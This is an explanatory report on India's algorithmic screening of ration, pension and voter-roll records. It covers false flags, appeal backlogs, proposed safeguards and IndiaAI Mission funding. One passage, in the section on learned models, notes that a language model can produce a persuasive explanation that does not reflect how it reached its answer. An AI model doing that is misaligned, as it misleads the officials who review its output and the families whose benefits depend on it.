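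These percentages measure different things. Software could catch 95% of spurious applications and still reject a third of the honest ones. The recheck's 7.5% is a share of disputed cancellations, while the state's 5% seems to be a share of all matches, so the recheck does not prove the state's claim false, though the journalists treat it as proof. The state could show whether its claim is true by publishing its sample tests.

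### What outsiders could find out

The journalists asked for Samagra Vedika's source code under the right to information law, and the IT department refused because Posidex had "rights over" it. Amnesty International notes that the law allows officials to release trade secrets when the public interest is large enough, and that the department did not consider whether it was in this case. Another official agreed to demonstrate the system to one of the reporters, but according to The Reporters' Collective, the reporter saw only a fast slide show and was not allowed to record or copy it.

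Amnesty International tried instead to test EntityMatch, the general matching product from Posidex that forms the basis of Samagra Vedika. The researchers planned to send it invented records for which they already knew the right matches, then count its errors and see whether some groups fared worse than others. They gave up after a year because access cost too much. Even a completed test would have left some doubt about Samagra Vedika, because Telangana's version may behave differently from the general product.

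The attempt did produce some information. Replies to information requests showed how the state structured its data. A state presentation to the World Bank suggested that the software compares names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names. The presentation began with the money the state could save and mentioned false accusations of fraud much later.

People outside the government and Posidex could not learn the threshold, the weight given to each detail, the error rates or who suffers most from the errors. Syed and Ali are common names in Hyderabad, so software that relies too heavily on names could make more false matches among Muslims, but outsiders can't check whether this happens.

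Reading the source code would have answered only some of these questions. The state could measure the errors by visiting a random sample of flagged households. It could then publish how many of them really own a car without revealing any of Posidex's code.

### Living pensioners listed as dead in Haryana

Haryana, in northern India, relies less on guesses from names because it links its databases through Aadhaar, but its family database, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, also listed living people as dead. Data-entry operators collected families' details in the villages, and a central system linked them to records of births, deaths, property, tax and electricity use, according to Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024). The state made the database compulsory for all welfare schemes in 2020. If neither electronic records nor a visit can establish a family's income, "logic-based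 artificial intelligence" estimates it.

Dhuli Chand, who was 102, stopped receiving his pension in March 2022 because the database listed him as dead. His family went to the district offices at least ten times. That September he rode through the town of Rohtak dressed as a bridegroom, with a band and a placard stating that he was alive. ThePrint reported that he showed journalists his Aadhaar card, his bank statements and his family ID, which came from the same database that listed him as dead. Officials restored the pension after he met a local politician.

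In August 2023 Haryana's chief minister admitted that 70% of the people whose old-age pensions the state had stopped because of the database (44,050 of 63,353) were eligible. The state had also stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows over three years because records listed them as dead. Many of them must really have died, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to how many in this larger group were wrongly cut off.

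The government did not tell the journalists whether data entry or the software's predictions had caused the errors. Daya Kor, a widow, lost her pension because the database gave her and her nine-year-old granddaughter incomes of 600,000 rupees each, a mistake that a simple check for children with salaries would have caught. Ram Chander and his wife got the family database to list them as alive in July 2022, but another government database still listed them as dead, and their pensions restarted only after they appeared in person at a district office. The Tribune's *Pension predicament* describes an error in a recipient's favour, in which the system approved a married father of two for a pension meant for unmarried people.

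Haryana also used the database to find people who were missing out on benefits. Between July 2022 and March 2023, it granted 39,175 old-age pensions without waiting for an application, according to Haryana Assembly (2023). Officials asked for each person's consent before starting a pension, but evidently did not always contact people before stopping one. A mistaken cancellation does more harm than a mistaken offer, because it can leave a widow with no income for months.

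### Why most flagged families can be entitled

Suppose a state uses record matching to find car owners among one million ration households. The software identifies 95% of the households that own a car and wrongly links a car to 5% of those that don't. The number of families it wrongly flags depends on how many households own a car, even though most people would call the software 95% accurate.

| Households that own a car | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged households that are entitled |
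|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (20,000) | 19,000 | 49,000 | 72% |
| 10% (100,000) | 95,000 | 45,000 | 32% |
| 30% (300,000) | 285,000 | 35,000 | 11% |

In the first row, nearly three in four flagged families are entitled to their grain. Software that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate in the same population, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the software works. The same arithmetic applies to other searches for rare cases, such as software that flags names on voter rolls.

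The share of flagged households that are entitled to benefits is *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*], where *p* is the share of households that are ineligible, *s* is the share of ineligible households that the software flags, and *f* is the share of entitled households that it wrongly flags.

Running the software again increases the share of flagged families that are entitled to benefits. Suppose officials visit all 68,000 flagged households in the first row and remove the 19,000 that own cars, leaving only 1,000 car owners on the list. If the state doesn't record which families it has cleared, the next run will flag the same 49,000 entitled families and at most about 950 car owners, so 98% of those flagged will be entitled. This matters for NIRMAL, the planned ration registry, because it would continuously recheck a list that earlier checks had already cleaned.

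### What field checks found nationally

The central government has run a similar search across the whole ration system. It looked for company directors, taxpayers with incomes above 600,000 rupees, vehicle owners, duplicates, dead people and people who had not collected grain for a long time. It also flagged anyone over 100, so it would have flagged Dhuli Chand for his age alone.

The search flagged 85.1 million people. States then removed 22.1 million of them and found 26.4 million eligible, according to the parliamentary reply in Eastern Mirror's *23,799 ineligible NFSA beneficiaries removed in Nagaland after verification drive*. Of the people with a reported result, 54% were eligible.

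That is only a rough error rate, because the reply gives no result for the other 36.6 million and states evidently recorded their checks differently. Out of more than 300,000 cases, Nagaland removed 23,799 people and reported only two as eligible. Either its flags were almost always right or officials rarely recorded the people they cleared. The total has also changed. Kashmir Life's *Over 43,000 Ineligible Ration Card Beneficiaries Removed in Jammu Kashmir, Parliament Informed* gives 59.6 million flagged and 23.5 million removed. Even so, tens of millions of entitled people would have lost their rations if states had treated every flag as proof.

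People flagged for checking are easily mistaken for people found ineligible. The Pioneer's *Centre may issue more ration cards after ineligible holders removed* reported that the ministry had identified 85.1 million "ineligible beneficiaries", but the ministry had only identified people whose eligibility needed checking.

### What a learned model changes

Samagra Vedika already used machine learning to match records, and then applied fixed rules such as the ban on owning a four-wheeler. A language model might improve the matching. It could match two transliterations of the same Telugu name, or separate a rickshaw puller's records from those of an expensive car's owner, since they are probably different people. If it cut wrong links from 5% of entitled households to 0.5%, the share of flagged families who are entitled would fall from 72% to about 21% in the first row of the table. That would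 be a large improvement, but the system would still flag some entitled families.

Replacing the eligibility rule with a learned classifier is a much bigger step. A classifier estimates from past cases how likely a household is to be ineligible, perhaps using its electricity bills and the pattern of its grain purchases. Bismillah Bee could disprove a claim about a car by finding its owner, but she would have far more trouble disproving a score of 0.91 based on dozens of details, none of which breaks the rules. The Pioneer's *Can AI pass Gandhi’s talisman?*, an opinion article about NIRMAL, describes a hypothetical migrant worker in Mumbai who collects three months of rations at once, as the rules allow, and is mistaken for a fraudster by a model trained to detect unusual purchases.

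If Telangana trained a classifier on its past cancellations without correcting them, the model would learn to reject families like the ones the state had already wronged. A language model can also write a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, and an official may find that harder to question than a line in a database.

Neither kind of model can correct a false death record if nothing in its data contradicts the record. With either kind, when few of the people checked are ineligible, many of those flagged can still be eligible. The legal criteria also stay the same. If the law excludes car owners, the state has to show that a family owns a car, even if the family's electricity bill looks suspicious.

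Telangana may be moving the other way. In July 2026 two campaign groups, the Internet Freedom Foundation and ASEEM, objected to the chief minister's plan for a "unified card" that would hold each resident's welfare profile. They said the plan includes AI profiling and aims to eliminate the "human interface" in welfare, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026). Under one proposed use, a death certificate would go automatically to the pensions database so that officials could remove the pensioner's name. This would save relatives a trip, but an incorrect death record could cut off a living person's pension, as has happened in Haryana.

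### When a state may act on a flag

A software flag is a good reason to check a household, but it should never be enough to end the household's benefit. The central government's stated policy is similar. It told Parliament in *Aadhaar Based e-KYC* (Department of Food and Public Distribution, 2025) that states decide on flagged cases after field verification, "so that genuine beneficiaries are not deleted".

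That policy needs more detail to work, because an official who is supposed to review a flag may simply approve it. Officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective that they followed the software because people lie about their wealth. A state could reduce the risk with these conditions:

- The household keeps its benefit until an official has finished the check.
- The flag identifies the record behind it, such as a car's registration number.
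- The official looks for evidence outside the merged profile, for instance by visiting the home or contacting the car's registered owner.
- Ending a benefit requires written reasons and evidence, while dismissing a flag does not. Telangana had this the wrong way round.
- The state records each cleared flag and corrects every linked database, so that the same mistake doesn't return the next month.
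- The department publishes how many households it checked for each type of flag and how many were entitled.

Visits are affordable if enough of the flags are correct. Suppose a visit costs 300 rupees and each household receives 20 kilograms of grain a month, worth 40 rupees a kilogram. In the first row of the table, visiting all 68,000 flagged households would cost 20.4 million rupees. Removing the 19,000 car owners would save about 182 million rupees a year, even though most of the visits would find nothing wrong.

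On the second run, the visits would cost 15 million rupees and recover only 9 million in the first year, so the state would have a good reason to stop or improve the software. A state that cancelled cards without the visits would record savings of about 480 million rupees, nearly all of it from withholding grain owed to entitled families.

Field checks bring back the discretion that Ranjan criticised. A dishonest inspector could clear a car owner for a bribe or threaten a poor family with removal. The state can limit this by having a second inspector revisit a random sample and by requiring a photograph or document for each removal. These precautions won't stop every bribe, but inspectors' mistakes are separate from the software's, so each check can help catch the other's errors.

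Some flags are also weak evidence that a household is ineligible. The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026) reports that Delhi cancelled about 144,000 cards for excess income and more than 35,000 because nobody had collected grain for a year. In the income cases, tax records showed a household member earning more than 600,000 rupees, well above even the higher limit that Delhi introduced that month. Those records are strong evidence if the tax office matched the right people. An unused card is much weaker evidence, because the holder may be ill, working in another state, or discouraged by repeated fingerprint rejections.

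Yet the central government planned to disable 15.8 million inactive cards from October 2026 and give holders three months to verify their eligibility and reactivate the cards, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). The government would lose little grain by checking eligibility before disabling the cards, provided that shops can't claim the quota for an unused card, and staff could find out why the holders had stopped coming.

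## Providing notice, a manual fallback and appeals

Even with field checks, some entitled families will lose their benefits, and a mistake that an official has approved is harder to undo than a software flag. Anyone about to lose a benefit or a right needs five things, in this order:

1. Notice before the loss.
2. A reason specific enough to answer.
3. Continued service until someone decides the case.
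4. A human with the power to decide it.
5. A deadline for the decision.

The revision of the voter roll in West Bengal, an eastern state with about 76.6 million registered voters, is India's largest recent test of these steps. The Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs elections, began the revision in November 2025. Much as with ration cards, software flagged doubtful entries, officials reviewed them, and people they ruled against could appeal. Unlike a lost ration, however, a missed vote cannot be made up later.

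### How the software flagged 13.6 million voters

Voters could stay on the roll without producing documents if they linked themselves or a relative to the 2002 roll, a step called mapping. According to The Reporters' Collective, the chief election commissioner said in October 2025 that "the burden of proof was shifting from the citizens to the database". Weeks before the draft rolls were due, the Commission switched on software to check these links for "logical discrepancies". The software applied five rules, and an honest voter can break any of them.

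| The software flagged a voter if | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| More than six voters claimed the same ancestor | A couple had seven children |
| The age gap with a parent was under 15 or over 45 years | A clerk wrote down the wrong age in 2002 |
| A grandparent was less than 40 years older | Two generations had children young |
| The relative's name differed from the old roll | One record has "Mohammad" and the other "Md" |
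| The voter's gender did not fit the name | Both men and women use the name |

The rules could also catch fraud, such as seven strangers claiming the same dead man as their grandfather. The exact wording of the rules is uncertain. The Supreme Court of India's *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2026), which produced a series of orders on the revision, gives the upper limit for a parent's age gap as 50 years instead of 45.

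The software's rules need only counting, subtraction and a comparison of names. Some press reports called the software AI, but The Reporters' Collective describes no model that learned from past cases. AI in a looser sense may have been used earlier, when computers converted the scanned 2002 rolls into text.

That conversion was probably a large source of false flags. A senior state election official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested its quality: "We don't know if the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60% accurate." Local staff also typed in the new forms by hand, which introduced more errors. If relatives' names were misspelled for 5% of 70 million voters, the name rule alone would wrongly flag 3.5 million people. In a separate investigation, The Reporters' Collective found that the software also listed some voters as unmapped although they or their ancestors appeared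 on the paper rolls.

The Commission had reason to expect this. In Bihar, where the national revision began, the Commission dropped software that searched for duplicate voters, and it told the Supreme Court that many of the suspected duplicates were not duplicates.

In mid-December the new software flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal, or 17% of the electorate. By 2 January the number had fallen to 9.5 million, and the Commission did not explain how it had resolved the other cases. On 19 January the Supreme Court put the number at about 13.6 million.

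### Notice without a clear reason

The Commission first planned to summon only unmapped voters, then extended the summons to people with discrepancies. Press reports in early January said 2.4 million of them would receive notices. According to the Court's January order, about 14 million people had received a notice, nearly all because of a discrepancy.

Most people did get notice before they lost anything, but they were less likely to know how to respond. The Commission had not put in writing what evidence would clear a flag, and The Reporters' Collective found that district officers in West Bengal had asked for such guidance without getting it. "Father's name does not match" is a poor reason because it leaves the voter guessing. A useful notice would state that her form gives her father's name as Abdul Rahim, that line 302 of the 2002 roll gives it as Abdul Rahman, and that his old voter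 card would resolve the mismatch.

The January order improved the procedure by telling the Commission to post the names of flagged voters at village and ward offices and give people ten more days after that to respond. Voters could send a representative, such as a political party's local agent. Officials had to hear them when they submitted documents, and could certify that they had received the papers. This receipt is valuable and easy to provide, since it stops officials from later claiming that someone never replied. But the order required only names on the posted lists, so a voter could still be listed without learning why she had been flagged.

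### Two minutes a case

By February the process had stalled. The state government and the Commission disagreed about whether the officials assigned to decide claims were senior enough, and on 20 February the Supreme Court described a "trust deficit" between the two sides. With their agreement, it asked the Calcutta High Court to lend serving and retired judges, known as judicial officers, to decide the pending cases. The Court expected the work to take a week or ten days. It soon allowed judges from neighbouring Jharkhand and Odisha to help, along with more junior judges from West Bengal, according to SCC Online's *WB SIR*.

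On 28 February the Commission published a roll with 6.37 million fewer names than in November. Another 6,006,675 people were on the roll but "under adjudication" and could not vote until a judicial officer cleared them (The Wire, 2026).

The judicial officers were independent and had the power to decide, safeguards that most people flagged by welfare software don't get, but they had very little time for each case. By the evening of 9 March they had decided 1.016 million objections, according to the Court's order of 10 March, which a law firm published as *Supreme Court order regarding S.I.R. Hearing in the tribunal* (2026). By 31 March they had decided 4.74 million, according to Verdictum's *West Bengal SIR| Apex Court Sets Up 19 Appellate Tribunals*. Between those dates they decided about 169,000 a day. The 10 March order mentions more than 700 officers, so each would have decided about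 240 cases a day, or one every two minutes in an eight-hour day. Assistants prepared papers and more officers may have joined later, but even twice as many officers would have had only about four minutes for each case.

The officers finished in early April. According to Commission data reported by ThePrint, they deleted more than 2.716 million people and kept more than 3.268 million, bringing total deletions since November to about 9.08 million. The officers' deletions equal only a fifth of the 13.6 million discrepancy flags, and some of the people they deleted were unmapped voters. Officials may have removed other flagged people earlier, but most flags evidently led to no deletion.

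### Losing the vote while an appeal waits

The Supreme Court ordered an appeal system on 10 March. Nineteen tribunals of retired High Court judges would hear appeals from people whom the judicial officers had removed and from objectors who thought the officers had wrongly kept someone. The tribunals had to review the full record and tell the parties the reasons for the original decision. They opened on 13 April, ten days before voting began in the state election, with more than 3.4 million appeals already filed.

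On the day the tribunals opened, the Supreme Court of India ruled that deleted voters could not vote merely because their appeals were pending. Only people who won their appeals by 21 April, or by 27 April in areas that voted later, would return to the roll in time to vote. At the pace the tribunals reached that summer, they could have decided about 13,500 appeals in those two weeks, or 0.4% of the total.

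The Court gave two reasons. Judicial officers had already checked the deleted voters, so their old place on the roll no longer counted in their favour. And if deleted voters could vote while their appeals were pending, objectors could demand that a pending appeal also stop other people from voting, which would reopen every case the officers had closed.

The first reason is reasonable, though two-minute decisions deserve less deference than ordinary judgments. The second equates the two kinds of appeal, though the harms are quite different. Someone wrongly deleted certainly loses her vote, while someone wrongly kept might not vote, and if he does, he adds one ballot among many thousands. The Court itself separated the two groups in November, when it said challenges to inclusion were not urgent.

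Provisional ballots might have avoided the problem. In the United States, people missing from the roll can generally cast a ballot that officials set aside and count only if they confirm the person was eligible. This would not have worked with a backlog that would take several years to clear, because West Bengal needed a result in May. With far fewer disputed cases, it would have preserved most people's votes without letting ineligible people affect the result.

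### What the first appeals show

By 7 August the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals, about 2% of the total. According to a right to information reply, 75,443 of these decisions put or kept voters on the roll and 7,339 excluded them. Chatterjee's *West Bengal SIR* describes the reply as showing that 91% of names were restored.

The 91% may be misleading because Chatterjee treats all 3.8 million appeals as coming from excluded voters, when many came from objectors. If a tribunal dismissed an objector's appeal, the voter stayed on the roll, and the reply may also count that as an inclusion. The percentage could therefore include people who had never lost their vote.

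Excluded voters filed 2.221 million of the appeals (58%), and the other 1.610 million (42%) challenged inclusions, according to Hindustan Times' *Deleted voters’ appeals to get priority, Supreme Court tells Bengal SIR tribunals* (2026). These are the best figures available, because they come from the Commission, which holds the records, and the Supreme Court relied on the same split in November. Sources had disagreed for months about the mix. In late August a lawyer told the Court that 80% of appeals challenged inclusions, according to Jain (2026), in *West Bengal SIR*. The Commission's first affidavit in September gave no breakdown, but its next one, which Jain reported on 21 September, gave the split above.

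The decided appeals are also not a random sample. In April the Supreme Court of India let people with urgent cases ask for an early hearing. Those who did so probably had better documents, better lawyers or more confidence than people still waiting, so their success rate may well be higher. The 91% rate therefore shouldn't be applied to all 2.2 million excluded voters. But even if only a quarter of their appeals succeed, about 555,000 eligible people lost their vote in the April election.

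The tribunals could replace this guesswork by choosing 1,000 excluded voters' appeals by lottery and hearing those first. The results would give the overall success rate to within about three percentage points. At their current pace, the tribunals would need about a day to do this.

### The Election Commission's case

The Commission argues that elections need an accurate roll, and an old roll inevitably contains people who have died or moved. Mapping was meant to spare most voters from finding documents. In West Bengal, judges whom both sides had accepted made the final decisions, and they kept more names than they deleted.

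In May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the revision in Bihar. Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court backs Bihar SIR exercise, upholds ECI’s powers to purify electoral* explains that the two judges found a clear basis for it in election law, which allows a special revision "at any time" for recorded reasons. They applied the proportionality test and judged the revision by how the Commission had carried it out, including the safeguards the Court had added along the way. They also held that being on the roll creates a presumption of eligibility, which officials can test. The usual protections of notice, inquiry, a hearing and a reasoned decision survived "in substance", even though the Commission had spread them across several stages.

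That judgment makes it hard to argue that the whole exercise was unlawful. It leaves open whether West Bengal's flags were accurate, because the Commission introduced the discrepancy software only after Bihar. The judgment's reasoning also makes the appeals more important, because if safeguards make a revision proportionate, a safeguard that takes ten years to reach someone can't do much to justify it.

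The Commission has been less convincing about the 1.61 million appeals against inclusions. *ECI Cites Supreme Court Orders To Justify Filing Of 16.10 Lakh Appeals* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the Commission defended them in October by citing the Supreme Court's orders. Those orders did allow objectors to appeal, but filing so many appeals put deleted voters in a much longer queue.

On 23 November the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear deleted voters' appeals first and postpone the others, which, according to Roy's *West Bengal SIR*, the state's chief electoral officer had filed. It also told the Commission to add more tribunals and find them better premises, and gave priority to voters in Kolkata, where a municipal election is approaching.

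Deleted voters have also allegedly been losing rations and other welfare. Dainik Jagran reported in November that the Court had asked the state government to respond to these allegations. According to Roy, the Court had sent such complaints to the Calcutta High Court in August. If the allegations are true, a family could lose its food rations because a name on a 2002 voter roll was misread, even though the ration law is unrelated to the voter roll.

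### How long the queue will take

The tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals by 7 August and 126,194 by 21 September, according to Hindustan Times' *In Bengal, voters await their fate as judicial tribunals’ functioning comes under* (2026). That is 43,412 decisions in 45 days, or about 965 a day. At that pace, the remaining appeals, about 3.70 million, would take roughly ten and a half years.

The average since the tribunals opened in April is lower, about 780 a day, and at that rate it would take nearly thirteen years. Dainik Jagran estimated in September that it would take more than twelve.

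Each tribunal decides about 51 appeals a day, counting weekends. The table shows how long the backlog would last if more tribunals worked at that rate. Hindustan Times' *3.7 million SIR appeals pending in Bengal; ECI proposes 42 election tribunals* (2026) reports the Commission's proposal for 42 tribunals, and the table assumes 42 is the new total. The last column slightly overstates the wait because the tribunals have already decided some excluded voters' appeals.

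| Tribunals | All appeals | Excluded voters' appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 42 | 4.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 486 | 150 days | 90 days |
| 811 | 90 days | 54 days |

Clearing all the appeals in 90 days would therefore take about 811 tribunals. That number is comparable to the more than 700 judicial officers the state found to decide the original cases. The state provided far more capacity for removing people from the roll than for hearing their appeals.

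Deciding 51 appeals a day is also fast when each is supposed to include a review of the full record. If each case took half an hour, meeting the 90-day target would require about 3,600 tribunals.

The Supreme Court said in August that it could not fix a timetable for the tribunals, according to Jain. Roy reports that later that month it said they should finish at least before the 2029 parliamentary election. With 42 tribunals working from September 2026 and hearing only excluded voters, the last of those appeals would end in July 2029, a couple of months after the likely date of that election. The Court is right that a rushed hearing can be unfair, but a court can decide what happens to people while they wait without setting a deadline for hearings.

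### How Aadhaar handles failures and complaints

Aadhaar has nearly the opposite weakness. Its rules provide for continued service, but offer little independent review when a shop ignores them.

The Aadhaar Act requires officials to accept another form of identification from people who have not been given a number. In an October 2017 circular on rations and other welfare schemes, UIDAI also told states not to refuse benefits because a fingerprint check had failed. Shops were to try another method, such as a one-time password. If nothing worked, they were to accept the physical card, hand over the grain and record the exception in a register.

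This is a good design because the person gets her food the same day and the register lets inspectors look for abuse. Its weakness is that the shopkeeper decides whether to use it. He may not know the rule, or may prefer to refuse her and sell the grain. Chhattisgarh was still telling its shops to accept alternatives nine years later.

UIDAI takes complaints through a telephone helpline, a website and its regional offices, and gives callers a reference number to track their complaints. India's national auditor found in its 2021 report that complaints to the regional offices did not get headquarters' attention, that UIDAI took too long to settle grievances, and that its complaint data were too muddled to analyse. Even a better helpline would be of limited use to someone refused grain at a ration shop, because UIDAI can correct an Aadhaar record but can't order the shopkeeper to hand over the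 grain.

The 2013 food security law does give officials that power. It created district grievance officers and state food commissions, and entitles people to a cash allowance if the state fails to supply their grain. On paper, the allowance is the best remedy because it makes the state pay for its delay. But someone whose scan fails has to work out whether the scanner, the shop, the ration list or UIDAI is at fault before she knows where to complain, and each office can send her to another.

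An AI service would add a model supplier to that list. The state should therefore accept complaints at one counter and one phone number, and make its own staff find out which part failed.

### A minimum standard for an AI benefits service

The table applies the five needs to software that flags households for removal from a benefit, beside what West Bengal's flagged voters received.

| Need | West Bengal's voters | An AI benefits service |
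|---|---|---|
| Notice | Summons, then names posted at local offices | A letter and a phone call at least 30 days before any change, and a visit if nobody replies |
| Reason | No written rule on what evidence would clear a flag | The exact record, where it came from, and the documents that would disprove it |
| Continued service | No vote while an appeal was pending | The full benefit until the decision |
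| Human decision | Judges, with about two minutes a case | An official outside the fraud team who can restore the benefit and correct the record |
| Deadline | None | 30 days, after which the household keeps its benefit |

Continuing service while a flag is reviewed costs the state money if the flag is right. If a household that is ineligible because it owns a car receives 20 kilograms of grain for an extra month, the state loses about 800 rupees at the prices used earlier. A family wrongly cut off has to buy that grain or go without, so the state should bear the cost of its own delay. Fraud that moves large sums quickly may justify stopping service before the review is finished, but the loss from a monthly grain ration is too small to justify it.

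The deadline needs the consequence in the table, which is that the household keeps its benefit if officials miss it. Without a consequence, officials will miss the deadline whenever they are busy. This one gives the department a reason to hire enough staff, and the department could still reopen the case later if it found new evidence.

A manual fallback needs its own staff, forms and budget. Inspectors should test it by sending someone with a ration card and fingerprints the scanner can't read to a ration shop, and checking whether that person receives grain. The fallback must also work when the whole AI service is down, so staff need a recent copy of the beneficiary list that they can read without the service.

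### Flagging no more people than the state can hear

West Bengal's worst mistake was probably flagging more people than its tribunals could hear in a reasonable time. Even a fair tribunal can't help people whose appeals it won't hear for years, and software can flag people much faster than a government can appoint judges. Before running the software, a state should therefore work out how many appeals it can hear and plan the number of flags around that.

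If *n* officials each decide *d* appeals a day, they can decide *n* × *d* × *t* appeals within a deadline of *t* days. If a share *a* of flagged people appeal, the state can flag at most *n* × *d* × *t* ÷ *a* people in that time and still decide every appeal by the deadline.

At 51 decisions a day each, West Bengal's 19 tribunals could hear about 87,000 appeals within the 90-day deadline. The software produced 13.6 million flags, and excluded voters filed 2.2 million appeals, about 16% of the number of flags. At that rate, the tribunals could handle the appeals arising from roughly 530,000 flags, and the software produced about 26 times as many. This limit is approximate because some appeals may have come from people removed for other reasons, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

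Suppose a benefits service has 40 appeal officers who each decide 12 cases a day, 22 working days a month. Together they can decide 10,560 cases a month. In the earlier record-matching example, the software flagged 68,000 households, 72% of which were entitled to their grain. If every entitled household appeals, the state can send out about 14,700 flags a month without creating a backlog, so it should spread the 68,000 over nearly five months, starting with the strongest matches. It could also hire more officers or raise the matching threshold so that the software flags fewer households.

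A department could cheat by making appeals difficult, since a lower *a* lets it flag more households. The state should therefore never set *a* below the share of flagged households that field checks find entitled. If a smaller share contest their flags, the notices are probably not reaching people.

Such a limit protects some people who are cheating, and a poor state with few officials would have to tolerate more fraud than a rich one. But the limit applies only until the state hires more people to hear cases, and savings from recovered grain can help pay for them.

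AI could also shorten the queue if the state let it clear flags but not uphold them. A language model could compare a voter's school certificate with the old roll, recognise that "Md" and "Mohammad" are the same name, and clear the flag within seconds. Staff would recheck a random sample of the cleared cases to catch forged documents. Any case the model could not clear would go to a human, who would decide without seeing the model's output. If this cleared 60% of the 2.2 million excluded voters' appeals, about 890,000 would remain, and 42 tribunals could finish in 14 months instead of nearly three years.

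## India's record in funding and running its own models

An AI system that recognises "Md" as short for Mohammad or explains a pension in Santali needs a model that handles Indian names and languages. India pays for several such models through the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees. It also subsidises chips, datasets, student fellowships and startups. The electronics ministry manages the mission through a unit called IndiaAI.

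### Budget and actual spending

The 103.7 billion rupees is a ceiling, and the government has spent very little of it. These figures come from the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). Financial years run from April to March.

| Financial year | First budget (billion rupees) | Revised budget | Actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|
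| 2024–25 | 5.52 | 1.73 | 0.19 |
| 2025–26 | 20.00 | 8.00 | 2.57 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 10.00 | | |

By the end of 2025 the mission had spent 2.76 billion rupees, or 2.7% of its ceiling. The ministry told the committee that it had used the early period to set up institutions and write guidelines, and that its work had since sped up. The committee described the 2026–27 budget as a 50% cut, but PRS reports a 25% increase because it compares that budget with the previous year's revised one.

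The awards officials announce are much larger than the payments. *India AI Mission* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, says the government had "disbursed" more than 11 billion rupees in computing subsidies, over 85% of it to developers of Indian models. That is about four times what the whole mission had spent by a month earlier, so the government had probably approved most of this money but not yet paid it.

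The five-year budget allocates over 40% of its money to computing. The website veda.ng, which has compiled ministers' replies to Parliament, reports 19.4 billion rupees for startup financing, 8.8 billion for skills and 2 billion for AIKosh, the national data repository. "Safe and Trusted AI", which covers safety tools, gets only about 0.2% of the total.

### Renting chips from private companies

The state doesn't buy most of the chips. It pays part of the rent on chips that private companies own:

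1. IndiaAI invited cloud companies to bid in August 2024. Nineteen applied and ten qualified, offering 18,693 GPUs against a target of 10,000, according to a ministerial reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025).
2. A startup, researcher, student or public body applies for computing time through an online portal, and officials approve or reject the request.
3. The provider runs the work in its own data centre. The user typically pays about 60% of the bill and the government pays the rest.

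This arrangement let India offer chips quickly without owning machines that soon go out of date. The portal had about 38,000 GPUs by early 2026, and fifteen companies had qualified as providers by July. But the early supply was concentrated. Yotta Data Services had 9,216 of the 11,657 GPUs at the three main providers in April 2025, according to Communications Today. The government is also setting up a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for sensitive work.

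PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), a government briefing, says that users pay less than 100 rupees an hour, but the price depends on the chip. The lowest bid for an NVIDIA H100, a common choice for training large models, was 153 rupees an hour, or about 92 after a 40% subsidy. The newer B200 cost 323 rupees an hour, which the same subsidy would reduce to 194.

Cheap GPUs have not been enough to attract users. *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (telecomlive, 2026) reports that only a fifth of the portal's GPUs were in use in March 2026, and attributes this to slow allocation, long deployment times and users' lack of money. According to an Economic Times report cited by veda.ng, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418. Most of the idle GPUs had therefore not been assigned to anyone, but about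 5,200 had been assigned and were still unused.

Government entities have more approved projects than any other group of users. Of the 190 approved projects in March 2026, 78 belonged to them, 46 to startups and small businesses, and 27 to researchers, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). These counts don't show who uses the most chips, since one model developer can need more computing than a hundred small projects.

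### Sarvam and what the state gets in return

Developers who want to build a large model apply separately. IndiaAI had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025, and it chose twelve developers over the first two rounds. They are working on twelve large models and eight small ones.

Sarvam was the first to win support. Both founders had worked on public technology, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*. Vivek Raghavan was Aadhaar's biometric architect, and Pratyush Kumar co-founded AI4Bharat, a research group that builds open language tools. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam to develop an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, according to Digital Terminal's *IndiaAI Mission Marks Milestone as National Compute Capacity Surpasses 34,000 GPUs*. In February 2026 the company unveiled two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

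A core team of about fifteen people at Sarvam trained both models from scratch on 4,096 H100s supplied by Yotta. The models cover at least 22 Indian languages. They have a *mixture-of-experts* design, which uses only some of the parameters for each request, so they cost less to run than their size suggests.

The government's share of the cost is unclear. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* reported a subsidy of 987 million rupees towards a computing bill of 2.47 billion, or 40%. A later PIB briefing counts the full 2.47 billion as government support. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* cites unnamed sources as saying large-model developers would get all their computing paid for. The *India AI Stack* briefing says startups get "up to 25%" through grants and equity.

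The state expects shares in return. Kumar called the deal a compute-for-equity arrangement, and Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government would get its stake through debentures, a form of debt that converts into shares. A stake of 1 to 2% is more consistent with the government having paid the full computing bill than the smaller subsidy. In June 2026 the software company HCLTech disclosed that it would pay 14.27 billion rupees for 10.46% of Sarvam, according to PropNewsTime. At that price, the full bill would buy about 1.8% of the company and the subsidy only 0.7%, though the debentures may convert at a discount.

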